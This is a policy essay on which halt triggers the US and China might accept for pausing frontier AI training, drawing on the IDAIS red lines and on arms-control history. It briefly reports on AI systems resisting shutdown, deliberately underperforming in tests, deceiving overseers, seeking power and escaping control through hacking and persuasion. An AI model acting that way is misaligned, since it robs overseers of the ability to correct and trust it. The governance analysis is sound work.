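# Cyberattack, persuasion and military autonomy as triggers for a US-China halt on AI training

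## What a halt trigger is and what the scientists' lists say

Several researchers have proposed that the United States and China agree, ahead of time, to stop training more powerful artificial intelligence if tests show that a system has become too dangerous. Such an agreement needs a list of halt triggers, the findings that would start the halt. The obvious place to look for them is the lists of red lines that scientists from both countries have already written, which set out uses or behaviours of AI that an international agreement would forbid. These lists include AI systems escaping their operators' control, which neither government wants. But they also include some tools for hacking, influencing foreign publics and fighting wars with less human involvement, and both governments want tools of these kinds. This raises the question of whether such items would have to be removed before Washington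 and Beijing would sign.

### Training, halts and triggers

Training is the stage at which a developer feeds huge amounts of data to a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers until it performs well. Frontier training is training at or beyond the limit of what anyone has built so far. It takes many specialised chips, and people usually measure it by compute, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed existing proposals and found that most would regulate models above some level of compute. The suggested levels run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold spread, and drafters expect to revise them as better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations. Compute is a crude guide to danger, but it is practical to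 regulate because chips are physical goods from a few suppliers and inspectors can count them.

Some campaigners, such as the group PauseAI, want a treaty that would pause development worldwide without waiting for a dangerous result, whereas a conditional halt would let developers continue until one appeared. The nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in an essay in Time shortly after the 2024 US election. Its signatories, which would have to include at least the United States and China, would promise to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. The essay built on "if-then commitments", an idea from a paper in *Science* by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. These are promises that take effect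 if someone finds red-line capabilities in a frontier system. The AI safety institutes would decide how close is too close. They are public bodies that Britain, the United States, China and other countries have set up to test advanced models. A developer could still build more general systems if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control stayed below, for example, 0.002% a year.

The following year, Scholefield and colleagues, two of them from the Observatory, worked out how the treaty would operate. The institutes set a compute threshold. Any developer whose model exceeds it must let auditors examine the model at intervals during development, and public auditors get at least partial access to its inner workings. The institutes must be convinced that the model poses no unacceptable risk. If they conclude that the risk is unacceptable, governments must ensure that development of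 the model stops. Governments check on each other by tracking chip sales, monitoring energy consumption and inspecting sites. Ideally, the treaty would cover military models as well as civilian ones.

A halt trigger is a finding about an AI system that obliges the parties to an agreement to stop training more capable systems. The 2024 and 2025 versions of the treaty differ on which findings count and what must stop. In the 2024 version, the only such finding was that a system was close to loss of control, and every signatory would then halt all potentially unsafe training on its territory. In the 2025 version, an unacceptable risk could come from loss of control, other malfunctions or malicious use, but the pause applied to the model in question. Malicious use includes hacking, which governments do themselves. The hard case combines the 2025 list of findings with the 2024 halt, and neither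 version quite contains it.

Somebody also has to determine whether a trigger has been met. Scholefield and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to build valid, reliable and comprehensive tests of AI models. A risk of 0.002% a year is far too small for such tests to confirm.

### The Beijing red lines

The best-known list signed by both Chinese and Western experts came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin began in October 2023. The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed the resulting statement, including the Turing Award winners Bengio, Hinton and Yao and a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, Fu Ying. On the second day the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials.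 The research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that the officials were enthusiastic, which is a good sign but doesn't commit them to anything.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five items:

1. **Autonomous replication or improvement.** An AI system should not have the ability to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as well as making an exact copy.
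2. **Power seeking.** An AI system should not act so as to increase its own power and influence unduly.
3. **Assisting weapon development.** An AI system should not substantially add to anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention.
4. **Cyberattacks.** An AI system should not have the ability to carry out cyberattacks autonomously where these cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
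5. **Deception.** An AI system should not have the ability to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely, or how able, it is to cross any of the other four lines.

The cyber item is narrower than its heading. If an AI model finds a weakness in a bank's software and a human hacker then breaks in through it, nobody has crossed the line, because the attack was not autonomous. An attack that does little damage does not cross it either. But the item is also broad in one respect, because it concerns what a system is able to do. A government could breach it by having a capable system that it never uses. "Autonomously" could describe an AI agent that an intelligence service points at a target and leaves to work alone, or an AI that attacks a target nobody chose. Governments have reason to want the first kind of system and to fear the second, and the signatories did not specify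 which they meant.

In the Beijing list, deception means an AI system deceiving the people responsible for it, so the term does not cover propaganda that a state generates with AI and aims at foreign voters. The only other item close to persuasion is the second, which mentions influence, but it concerns only the AI system's own influence. The list does not mention battlefield autonomy, the ability of a weapon to select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. A drone that selects its own targets could stay within all five lines. Of the three capabilities that governments supposedly value too much to give up, the list therefore includes only cyberattack, in a restricted form.

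The signatories called the list non-exhaustive and meant to add to it, but their later meetings have mostly refined its use. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the 2024 Venice meeting, proposes that developers demonstrate to their own national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. In April 2026 the group met in London and turned to attacks that people carry out with AI. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* describes the group's call for states to treat the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) recounts the signatories' warning that, on current trends, non-state actors with limited skills could have some state-level hacking tools within a year.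 Both the US and Chinese governments have cause to fear such third parties.

### The Global Call, and the step from red line to trigger

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which a coalition launched around the UN General Assembly in September 2025, presses governments to agree on enforceable boundaries for AI. It prescribes no list, but its examples include both autonomous weapons and cyberattacks. The Future Society, one of the organisations behind it, later published a fuller account, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), with chapters on loss of control, on offensive cyber capabilities, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, on AI control of critical infrastructure, on lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation, and on human rights. This range is wider than the Beijing list, and it mixes things people do with AI with things AI systems might do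 by themselves. An open-ended campaign can be this broad because its supporters have to agree only that some boundaries should exist, which is easier than agreeing where each one runs.

Neither document proposes a coordinated halt. For enforcement, the Beijing signatories proposed that governments register models and training runs above certain thresholds, that developers have to show their systems stay within the lines, and that countries gain access to global markets only if an international audit finds their domestic rules up to standard. Under these rules, a system that crosses a line should never reach the market, and its developer bears the loss while competitors continue their work.

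If the same line is used as a halt trigger, a finding about one company's model would stop frontier training at every company in the US and China. Someone can sincerely believe that no AI should be able to mount a damaging cyberattack and still think it absurd to suspend the whole industry when one can. The scientists' signatures are therefore evidence of what they consider unacceptable, but only weak evidence of what they would stop the world's AI training for. A government's support for a prohibition is even weaker evidence that it would accept the same line as a trigger, because a badly drawn trigger could make it lose its place in a race it thinks it is winning, rather than just a product.

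### The mutual-fear test

One common response to this problem is the mutual-fear test: a trigger should name only capabilities that each state expects to be harmed by, whoever holds them. "Whoever" includes the state itself, its rival, criminals, terrorists and an AI system acting for itself. An item on a list passes if each government says it would be worse off if its rival had the capability, and also worse off if it had the capability itself. No author appears to state the test in quite this form. The name is a label for a widespread argument, usually expressed as the remark that the two countries share some dangers from AI and compete over the rest. The analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) took roughly that view.

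The mutual-fear test is stricter than a bargain requires. An item fails the test if at least one government would be glad to have it for itself, but that government might still trade it away. Two states that each want a weapon may both prefer a world in which neither has it to one in which both do. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Beijing signatories invoke, bound states that had built and stockpiled the weapons they renounced.

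With that reservation, the items can be sorted provisionally. The clearest feared-only items are replication without human approval, power seeking by an AI system, and deception of overseers. There is decent evidence that Chinese officials worry about these. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* quotes TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI. In September 2026, TC260 noted a trend towards recursive self-improvement, asked whether it might escape human control, and named disobedience and deception among the risks of AI models. As early as 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations had warned the Security Council about AI becoming a "runaway wild horse". MIRI, a research institute in California, favours an international halt and was looking for encouraging statements, so its collection may overstate Chinese concern. Still, the TC260 text is detailed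 enough to include industry reports of models resisting shutdown and deliberately underperforming in tests, and a standards body has little reason to mention those for show.

Offensive cyber capability belongs with the prized items. In March 2026 China protested at press reports that the US Department of War was talking to AI companies about cyber operations against Chinese networks (Zhao, 2026, *Beijing expresses concerns over US plan to partner with AI firms*). If the reports are right, Washington wants the capability, and the protest shows that Beijing fears it in American hands, a pattern that fails the test. Battlefield autonomy belongs in the same group for now, even though Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have since agreed that humans should have a part in military decisions, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu,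 2026). Persuasion aimed at foreign publics would also belong there if it were added to the Beijing list.

Two items are disputed. Whether the third Beijing item passes depends on who would be using the AI. Both governments have reason to fear that AI will help a terrorist group make a biological weapon, but both also maintain nuclear arsenals and would welcome a model that helped their own weapons laboratories. Self-improvement raises a similar problem. Everyone fears an AI that rewrites itself in secret, but a country would want one that speeds up its AI research with its engineers' approval, and only the item's wording about human approval separates the two.

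Scholefield and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which the British government published with contributions from 33 countries, counts persuasion and offensive cyber capabilities among the abilities associated with loss of control. An AI system that wanted to escape would need to break into computers and persuade people to help it. A capability that a state values for its own use may therefore also make loss of control possible.

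### The official talks so far

Governments have been far less specific. Chinese and American officials held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao of the Chinese foreign ministry co-chaired it with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House. The blog Geopolitechs, which relayed the Chinese readout, noted that the two sides had very limited consensus and reached no agreement.

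When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the two sides agreed to resume talks. Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. In DigiChina's forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists weighed what the editors called the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. The two sides then held a session in September as part of their trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described it as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

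Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026 produced a more formal arrangement. The seventh of the eight outcomes in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) establishes a China-US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, schedules the next exchange for November 2026, and provides a bilateral channel to communicate about AI incidents. It does not specify any forbidden capability or any circumstance in which either side would stop training. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), saw no major breakthrough in the summit as a whole, though some experts thought the working-level arrangements were important.

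It is unclear whether the November round took place. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said beforehand that the two countries would use a dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship in general, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), but this was not the dialogue their officials had scheduled. Five days later, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the next dialogue as set for November, and no report of a separate session seems to have appeared by early December. The Caixin article, by Gilad Abiri, proposes that the two governments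 next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

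## The case for keeping only what both states fear

Governments seldom give up a weapon that works. People who want a shorter list of triggers therefore propose trimming the capabilities that governments prize, namely hacking, persuasion and battlefield autonomy, so that both states will sign. The list would keep AI systems that escape control, seek power or deceive their overseers. Supporters also argue that a government that signs away something it badly wants has a reason to cheat from the first day, and that the cheating could bring down the rest of the treaty.

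### Why states give up some weapons and keep others

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, surveyed attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient bans on poison to the recent treaties on land mines and cluster munitions, and asked why some succeeded. They explain the results by desirability and feasibility. Desirability is how much states want the restraint, which depends on how each weighs a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, meaning the injuries, civilian deaths and instability it causes. Feasibility is whether the restraint can last once states want it. That depends on how clear the rule is, whether armed forces can obey it in practice, whether each side can see what the other is doing, and how many countries have to agree.

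Scharre and Lamberth's main example is the contrast between nuclear weapons and poison gas. Nuclear weapons are much more horrible, yet most states have given up gas while the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals. They attribute the difference to military value. Gas is of some use because it forces enemy troops into masks in which they see, breathe and shoot badly, but it gives no decisive advantage, and an enemy can answer in kind. Smaller cases fit the pattern. Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet in the First World War after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any soldier found with one. The ban on permanently blinding lasers has held partly because armies may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily.

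A rule that only restricts how a weapon is used can also fail if the weapon is useful. Maritime law once required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before it sank a merchant ship. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War, but surfaced submarines were vulnerable even to lightly armed merchant ships, and the rule collapsed. Lamberth and Scharre, who recount this history in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that complete bans usually work better in wartime than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. That gives those who want a shorter list of triggers a reason to delete a difficult one rather than attach exceptions to it.

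Scharre and Lamberth wrote about weapons, not about halting AI training, but their criteria carry over fairly easily, and the disputed AI capabilities do badly on most of them. Governments value all three. Many of their uses cause little visible horror; stealing files from a foreign ministry, for example, kills no one. Harmful uses are hard to separate from legitimate ones, because a model that finds software flaws for a company to repair will find the same flaws for an attacker. Software is also easy to copy and hide. Scharre and Lamberth consider reciprocity, the fear that a rival will respond in kind, the main thing that keeps states to their promises, but it works poorly when the victim of an attack cannot be sure who carried it out.

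In 2015 the United States and China each promised not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes that agreement as short-lived and unenforceable.

Still, military value is only one factor in this framework and does not rule out an agreement by itself. Washington and Moscow signed treaties limiting weapons that both of them valued.

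### The ban on biological weapons

The United States had made biological weapons since the Second World War and held stocks of several agents when President Richard Nixon ordered a review in 1969. His officials concluded that the weapons had little use in battle. Germs take days to disable anyone, wind and sunlight make the results unpredictable, and an epidemic can spread back to the country that started it. American nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. Biological weapons were also cheap, so an arms race in them would mostly have helped countries that could not afford nuclear weapons. On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological warfare, even in retaliation, and confined American research to defence. The following February he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, and the army then destroyed its stocks.

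Nixon gave up America's biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The Biological Weapons Convention came later, opening for signature on 10 April 1972 and taking effect in 1975. It forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons. It has no inspectors, because Britain, which had proposed the treaty, thought verification was not technically possible, and the United States had already disarmed and so had less reason to insist on it. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

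The Soviet Union signed the convention and then enlarged its own programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system to add to the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

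Trimmers can treat this history almost as an experiment. The same text bound both states, but the one that still wanted the weapon cheated for most of two decades, while the one that had lost interest complied. Lamberth and Scharre count biological weapons among the pre-emptive bans that succeeded, which seems generous when one signatory had just destroyed a stockpile and another was building a bigger one. But they accept partial success as success, and no state has openly used such weapons in war since.

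This history is awkward for trimmers too, because the mutual-fear test depends on knowing whether a rival fears a capability or only says so, and a government can't easily tell that from outside. When Washington gave up biological weapons, it thought they were of little use to anyone, and it misjudged Moscow. Moscow also misjudged Washington. Ken Alibek, a senior official of Biopreparat who emigrated in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement.

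### A worked example

The invented numbers below illustrate the logic. They show what state A gains or loses in each situation, and state B's payoffs mirror them.

| Who holds the capability | State A's payoff if the capability is prized | State A's payoff if it is feared-only |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | +3 | −4 |
| Only B | −5 | −4 |
| Both | −2 | −8 |

The first case, the prized capability, is a prisoner's dilemma. If B abstains, A gets +3 by building and 0 by abstaining, so A builds. If B builds, A gets −2 by building and −5 by abstaining, so A still builds. B reasons the same way. Both end up at −2, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if neither built.

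With the feared-only capability, the incentives reverse. If B abstains, A gets −4 by building and 0 by abstaining. If B builds, A gets −8 by building too and −4 by abstaining. A does better by abstaining whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both abstain and stay at 0.

A treaty could in principle get the two states out of the first situation, but only if they can catch cheating. Suppose both have promised not to build the prized capability and A builds it secretly. Let *q* be the chance that B finds out and builds its own in response. A's expected payoff from cheating is 3(1 − *q*) − 2*q* = 3 − 5*q*, while keeping the promise yields 0. Cheating is therefore worthwhile if *q* is below 0.6, so B has to detect at least three violations in five. For the feared-only capability, the required detection rate is zero because a state that cheated would only hurt itself.

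In 1972, the two governments had different incentives. The Americans no longer wanted biological weapons and would have abstained even without a treaty. The Soviet leaders behaved as if they prized the weapons, and they were unlikely to be caught.

A treaty covering only the capabilities both states fear would be useful even if both would abstain from building them without one, because a company could produce an AI system that escapes control by accident. It might be trying to make something profitable, and it may press on because its competitors are doing so. The treaty adds an agreed moment at which everyone stops. But a halt also suspends work on useful systems, which the table leaves out. A government will accept a halt only if the danger seems worse to it than losing that work, and supporters of the shorter list think that this is likely only for dangers the government would face even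 from its own machines.

The example also shows why trimmers would remove from the list of triggers the capabilities that governments prize. A government that hides a hacking model must keep inspectors out of the laboratory that trained it, which is the same laboratory they would have to visit to look for signs of lost control. A trigger on hacking could also fire when neither government feels endangered. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recount Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. Two months later Washington restricted foreign access to the model but did not halt training. A government that has ignored one trigger in such a case will find the next one easier to ignore.

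### Who wants a narrow agenda, and what they would narrow

Geoffrey Hinton explained the idea behind keeping only shared fears in a Chinese state television programme, 央视新闻's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”* (2026). He said the United States and the Soviet Union opposed each other on many things but could cooperate to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that today no country wants AI to take over. American officials use similar language. Scott Bessent described the new dialogue in November 2026 as a guard against shared risks, according to ChinaTechNews.com (2026), although Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead.

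Many analysts have recommended a narrow agenda for US-China talks, but most of them are not arguing for a shorter list of halt triggers. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, want technical experts from both countries to meet regularly to discuss how to test models and reduce their risks. The two sides would not trade concessions, and red lines might come up only after a long period of building trust. Chip export controls and open-source policy would be excluded. Their short list of topics still includes models that enable offensive cyberattacks, along with help in making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and failures such as defective code in critical infrastructure. A government gives up little by discussing cyberattacks, so we can infer little from this list about which halt triggers the two states would accept.

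Others also prefer talk to commitments. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends crisis channels and voluntary norms but opposes binding commitments. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now, and proposes that each country improve AI safety separately, in parallel. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue from earlier military contacts that dialogues between the two countries can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. That is decent evidence about what keeps officials talking, but it doesn't address limits on what either country may build.

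Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, does not expect arms control from the talks either. But in a passage that MacCarthy and Schonander quote, he suggests a crisis-management mechanism in which the two governments define red lines on subjects including AI-enabled cyber operations, autonomous military escalation, biosecurity and the theft of models. His list keeps two of the items that supporters of a shorter list would delete. These red lines would govern how states behave in a crisis, so a state could respect them and still train whatever it liked.

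The best support for trimming the list of triggers comes from Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on President Joe Biden's National Security Council and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May 2026 summit, he discusses the 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He thinks nuclear weapons are "likely a class of one" among military uses of AI, because in every other case both countries would refuse to give up the advantage. If he is right, the two countries will not agree to triggers based on hacking or autonomous weapons.

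MacCarthy and Schonander cite him as wanting the dialogue to aim at limits on both countries' AI. In his own article he is more cautious. For now, he wants a dialogue devoted only to safety, together with tighter export controls. He thinks real limits could follow once the American lead had grown from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, because China would then have reason to fear American AI and accept a bargain. Triolo has questioned whether talks on safety could survive such pressure.

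McGuire's argument also counts against trimming the list, because he blames China's refusal mainly on the gap between the countries. He argues that China wants to catch up and will reject anything that stops it from doing so. A halt would keep China in second place whether a hacking tool or an escaped model triggered it. He adds that any agreement would be impossible to verify at present. If he is right, a short list would be easier to sign than a long one, but Beijing would probably sign neither. The official record gives him some support. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China's minister of state security named six principal risks of AI, and Beijing still refused to slow down.

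Of these proposals, only the one from the Center for American Progress, another Washington think tank, is directly about limiting development soon. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published shortly before the September talks, urged the two governments to discuss slowing frontier development because of the risk of losing control. It also urged them to define a "genuine security threat" that would oblige them to take steps to slow it, with a definition that should start narrow and could widen later. This is very close to a halt trigger, but it would not require a complete halt. The other suggestions were an emergency line, a regular working group, the open publication of research on keeping AI under control, and a joint statement by the two presidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit produced the emergency line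 but no formal AI agreement.

The think tank thought Beijing might agree out of self-interest. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and the party probably expects such a system to come from a hurried American company before a Chinese one. The security minister's list of six risks included a threat to the political regime.

Starting with a narrow list and widening it later seems to offer a treaty now without giving up the other items for good. Scharre and Lamberth lend this approach some support. They find that successful agreements often build on earlier ones, and that the land mine ban probably made the cluster munitions ban possible. The Biological Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent, because its drafters left out verification and governments had still not managed to add it three decades later. Anyone who drops items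 intending to restore them later should write down how that will happen, because the states that wanted them removed will have to agree to their return.

Chinese scholars also favour a limited agenda, and most of them include hacking in it. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises several of their articles from May 2026. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considered a sweeping framework unrealistic and preferred narrow areas of shared risk, such as the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state actors. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also wanted a limited scope, one that included cyberattacks, loss of control and AI in nuclear command. An essay from Tsinghua's centre for international security (CISS) calls misuse by non-state actors the clearest opening for early cooperation.

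*中美AI合作有何新空间* (张, 2026), a commentary by Zhang Rui in the business outlet Yicai, comes closer to supporting a shorter list of triggers. Zhang proposes dividing AI into areas for competition, which include military AI and the ability to attack critical infrastructure, and areas for cooperation, which include AI safety and crisis communication. But Zhang is asking which technologies the two countries can safely work on together, and they might still agree to limit a weapon they refuse to share.

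### Beijing's line between threat and competition

The phrase "genuine security threat" comes from China. On 30 August 2026 a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV set out conditions for the coming talks in a post whose title translates roughly as "Anthropic has caught the American disease". Beijing often uses the account to signal official thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The post is not itself a government statement.

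Yuyuan Tantian's (玉渊谭天) *Anthropic得了美国病* (2026) sets out two principles. The first is that the parties must separate real threats to security from mere technological competition. They can jointly test and limit capabilities that could cause serious harm, but nobody should secretly interfere with ordinary research and commercial use, and all participants must draw the line together. The second is that the United States must first show that the rules bind American companies too. Before asking China to restrict models, for example, it should investigate its own firms and subject them to outside audits.

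The Center for American Progress built its proposal on the offer of joint limits. But unlike the mutual-fear test, the first principle sorts capabilities by how much damage they could do, regardless of whether a government would like to have them. A model that could shut down a country's power grid is presumably capable of serious harm, so hacking could be among the capabilities that the two countries may limit. The post objects to Washington treating cheap, openly available Chinese models as a security threat, but it doesn't ask anyone to remove cyberattacks from the agenda.

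A later commentary on a Chinese state website applies similar reasoning to military AI. Xie Hui (谢, 2026), in *中国AI威胁论*, objects that Western politicians and media treat American military AI as innovation and Chinese military AI as a threat. Xie argues that if armies' use of AI is dangerous, the same standard should apply to every country, and governments should discuss human control, misjudgement and legal responsibility together. A trigger that covered both countries' systems in the same way might satisfy this demand for equal treatment, at least on paper.

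After the September summit, the account returned to the subject in 央视新闻's *玉渊谭天丨摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026), which describes the channel for reporting AI incidents and efforts to keep AI from terrorists as the low-hanging fruit of cooperation. It suggests that the next task is to agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a severe loss of control. The two sides currently mean different things by a major risk. Americans worry about a catastrophe for humanity, while the Chinese side is more concerned with specific harms from AI in use. So even the items that advocates of a shorter list regard as safe lack a shared definition. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told the account that time had been very short in September, and that the two delegations had mostly stated their attitudes and concerns.

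## The case for keeping the scientists' list whole

The United States and the Soviet Union signed several treaties limiting weapons that both wanted. People who would keep hacking on the list of triggers can cite these treaties as evidence that a government may accept limits on a capability it prizes. The IDAIS scientists who drew up the Beijing red lines also credited cooperation between scientists and governments during the Cold War with helping to avert a nuclear catastrophe, and called for similar coordination on AI.

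### The nuclear test bans

A nuclear test ban lets governments keep the bombs they have, but slows improvement by stopping them from testing new designs. Similarly, under a halt on AI training, the United States and China could keep the hacking tools they had already built but could not train better models.

Diplomats originally wanted to ban every nuclear test. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that about 170 stations on land could detect underground explosions down to roughly five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. American tests that autumn suggested that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had believed, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963, the United States wanted at least seven visits a year and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number, and in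 August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that did not ban underground tests.

The 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It permits them underground as long as no radioactive debris crosses the testing country's borders, according to the National Archives' *Milestone Documents*. Governments can check on each other from outside, using satellites, aircraft that sample the air and microphones in the sea. The treaty is still in force, though France and China refused to sign it. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

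The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which still allowed underground tests, did little to slow weapon design. The nuclear powers kept testing underground to develop new weapons, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, a doctors' movement that campaigns against nuclear weapons. The United Nations reports that 75% of Cold War test explosions took place underground. A halt on AI training could similarly allow development to continue by means it doesn't cover. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a ceiling on the computing power used in training would not stop AI from improving, because developers would still find better data and algorithms.

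In 1974 Washington and Moscow agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty then stalled in the US Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating, as Michael Krepon recounts in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. American analysts judged the size of Soviet explosions from the tremors they produced. The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried tremors better than the rock in Nevada, which made the Soviet explosions look bigger than they were. In 1988 each side let the other measure an explosion at its test site, and the treaty took effect in December 1990. The limit took sixteen years to come into force even though physicists knew how to measure an explosion, and nobody has a unit like the kiloton for skill at hacking.

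President Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere. The nuclear powers keep their warheads and laboratories and may still run computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction.

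China also signed the treaty, though it has never ratified it. Its signature seems to conflict with McGuire's view that Beijing will reject any limit that holds it in second place. *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, from the Arms Control Association, lists 45 tests by China and 1,030 by the United States. But China had finished a last series of tests that July, and it wanted only a small arsenal, for which 45 tests may have been enough. A government would find it harder to decide that it had enough AI, because nobody knows how much it will need.

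A ban of this kind also protects whoever is ahead. When President Trump raised the possibility of new American tests in 2025, the specialists quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) thought other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up.

A worldwide network of stations monitors the ban on nuclear tests by listening for explosions and sampling the air for radioactive traces. Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the head of a group that campaigns for the treaty, describes the network as more effective than the negotiators expected. But the treaty has not taken effect, because nine countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Inspectors therefore cannot visit a suspicious site at short notice, and very small explosions could go undetected. Early in 2026 the United States alleged that China had carried out such an explosion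 at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The seismic data are inconclusive. China and Russia deny testing, as Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, while Trump has threatened to resume American tests "on an equal basis".

The US government has also tried to get better information. The NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of American warheads, announced in September that it had set off conventional explosives under Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests. A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns* that the administration was pressing China to agree to visits to each other's nuclear sites.

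The best historical evidence for keeping hacking on the list is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never taken effect. Since it opened for signature in 1996, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested nuclear weapons, and none of them signed it. The major nuclear powers all value these weapons, yet they have at least refrained from open tests for thirty years.

### Missile defences and intermediate-range missiles

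The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Each side could have up to 100 interceptors at each of two sites, and a later agreement cut this to one site. Both kept their offensive missiles and could continue research on defences. They relied on satellites to check compliance, and each promised not to interfere with the other's. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and took the radar down. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002 because President George W. Bush wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea.

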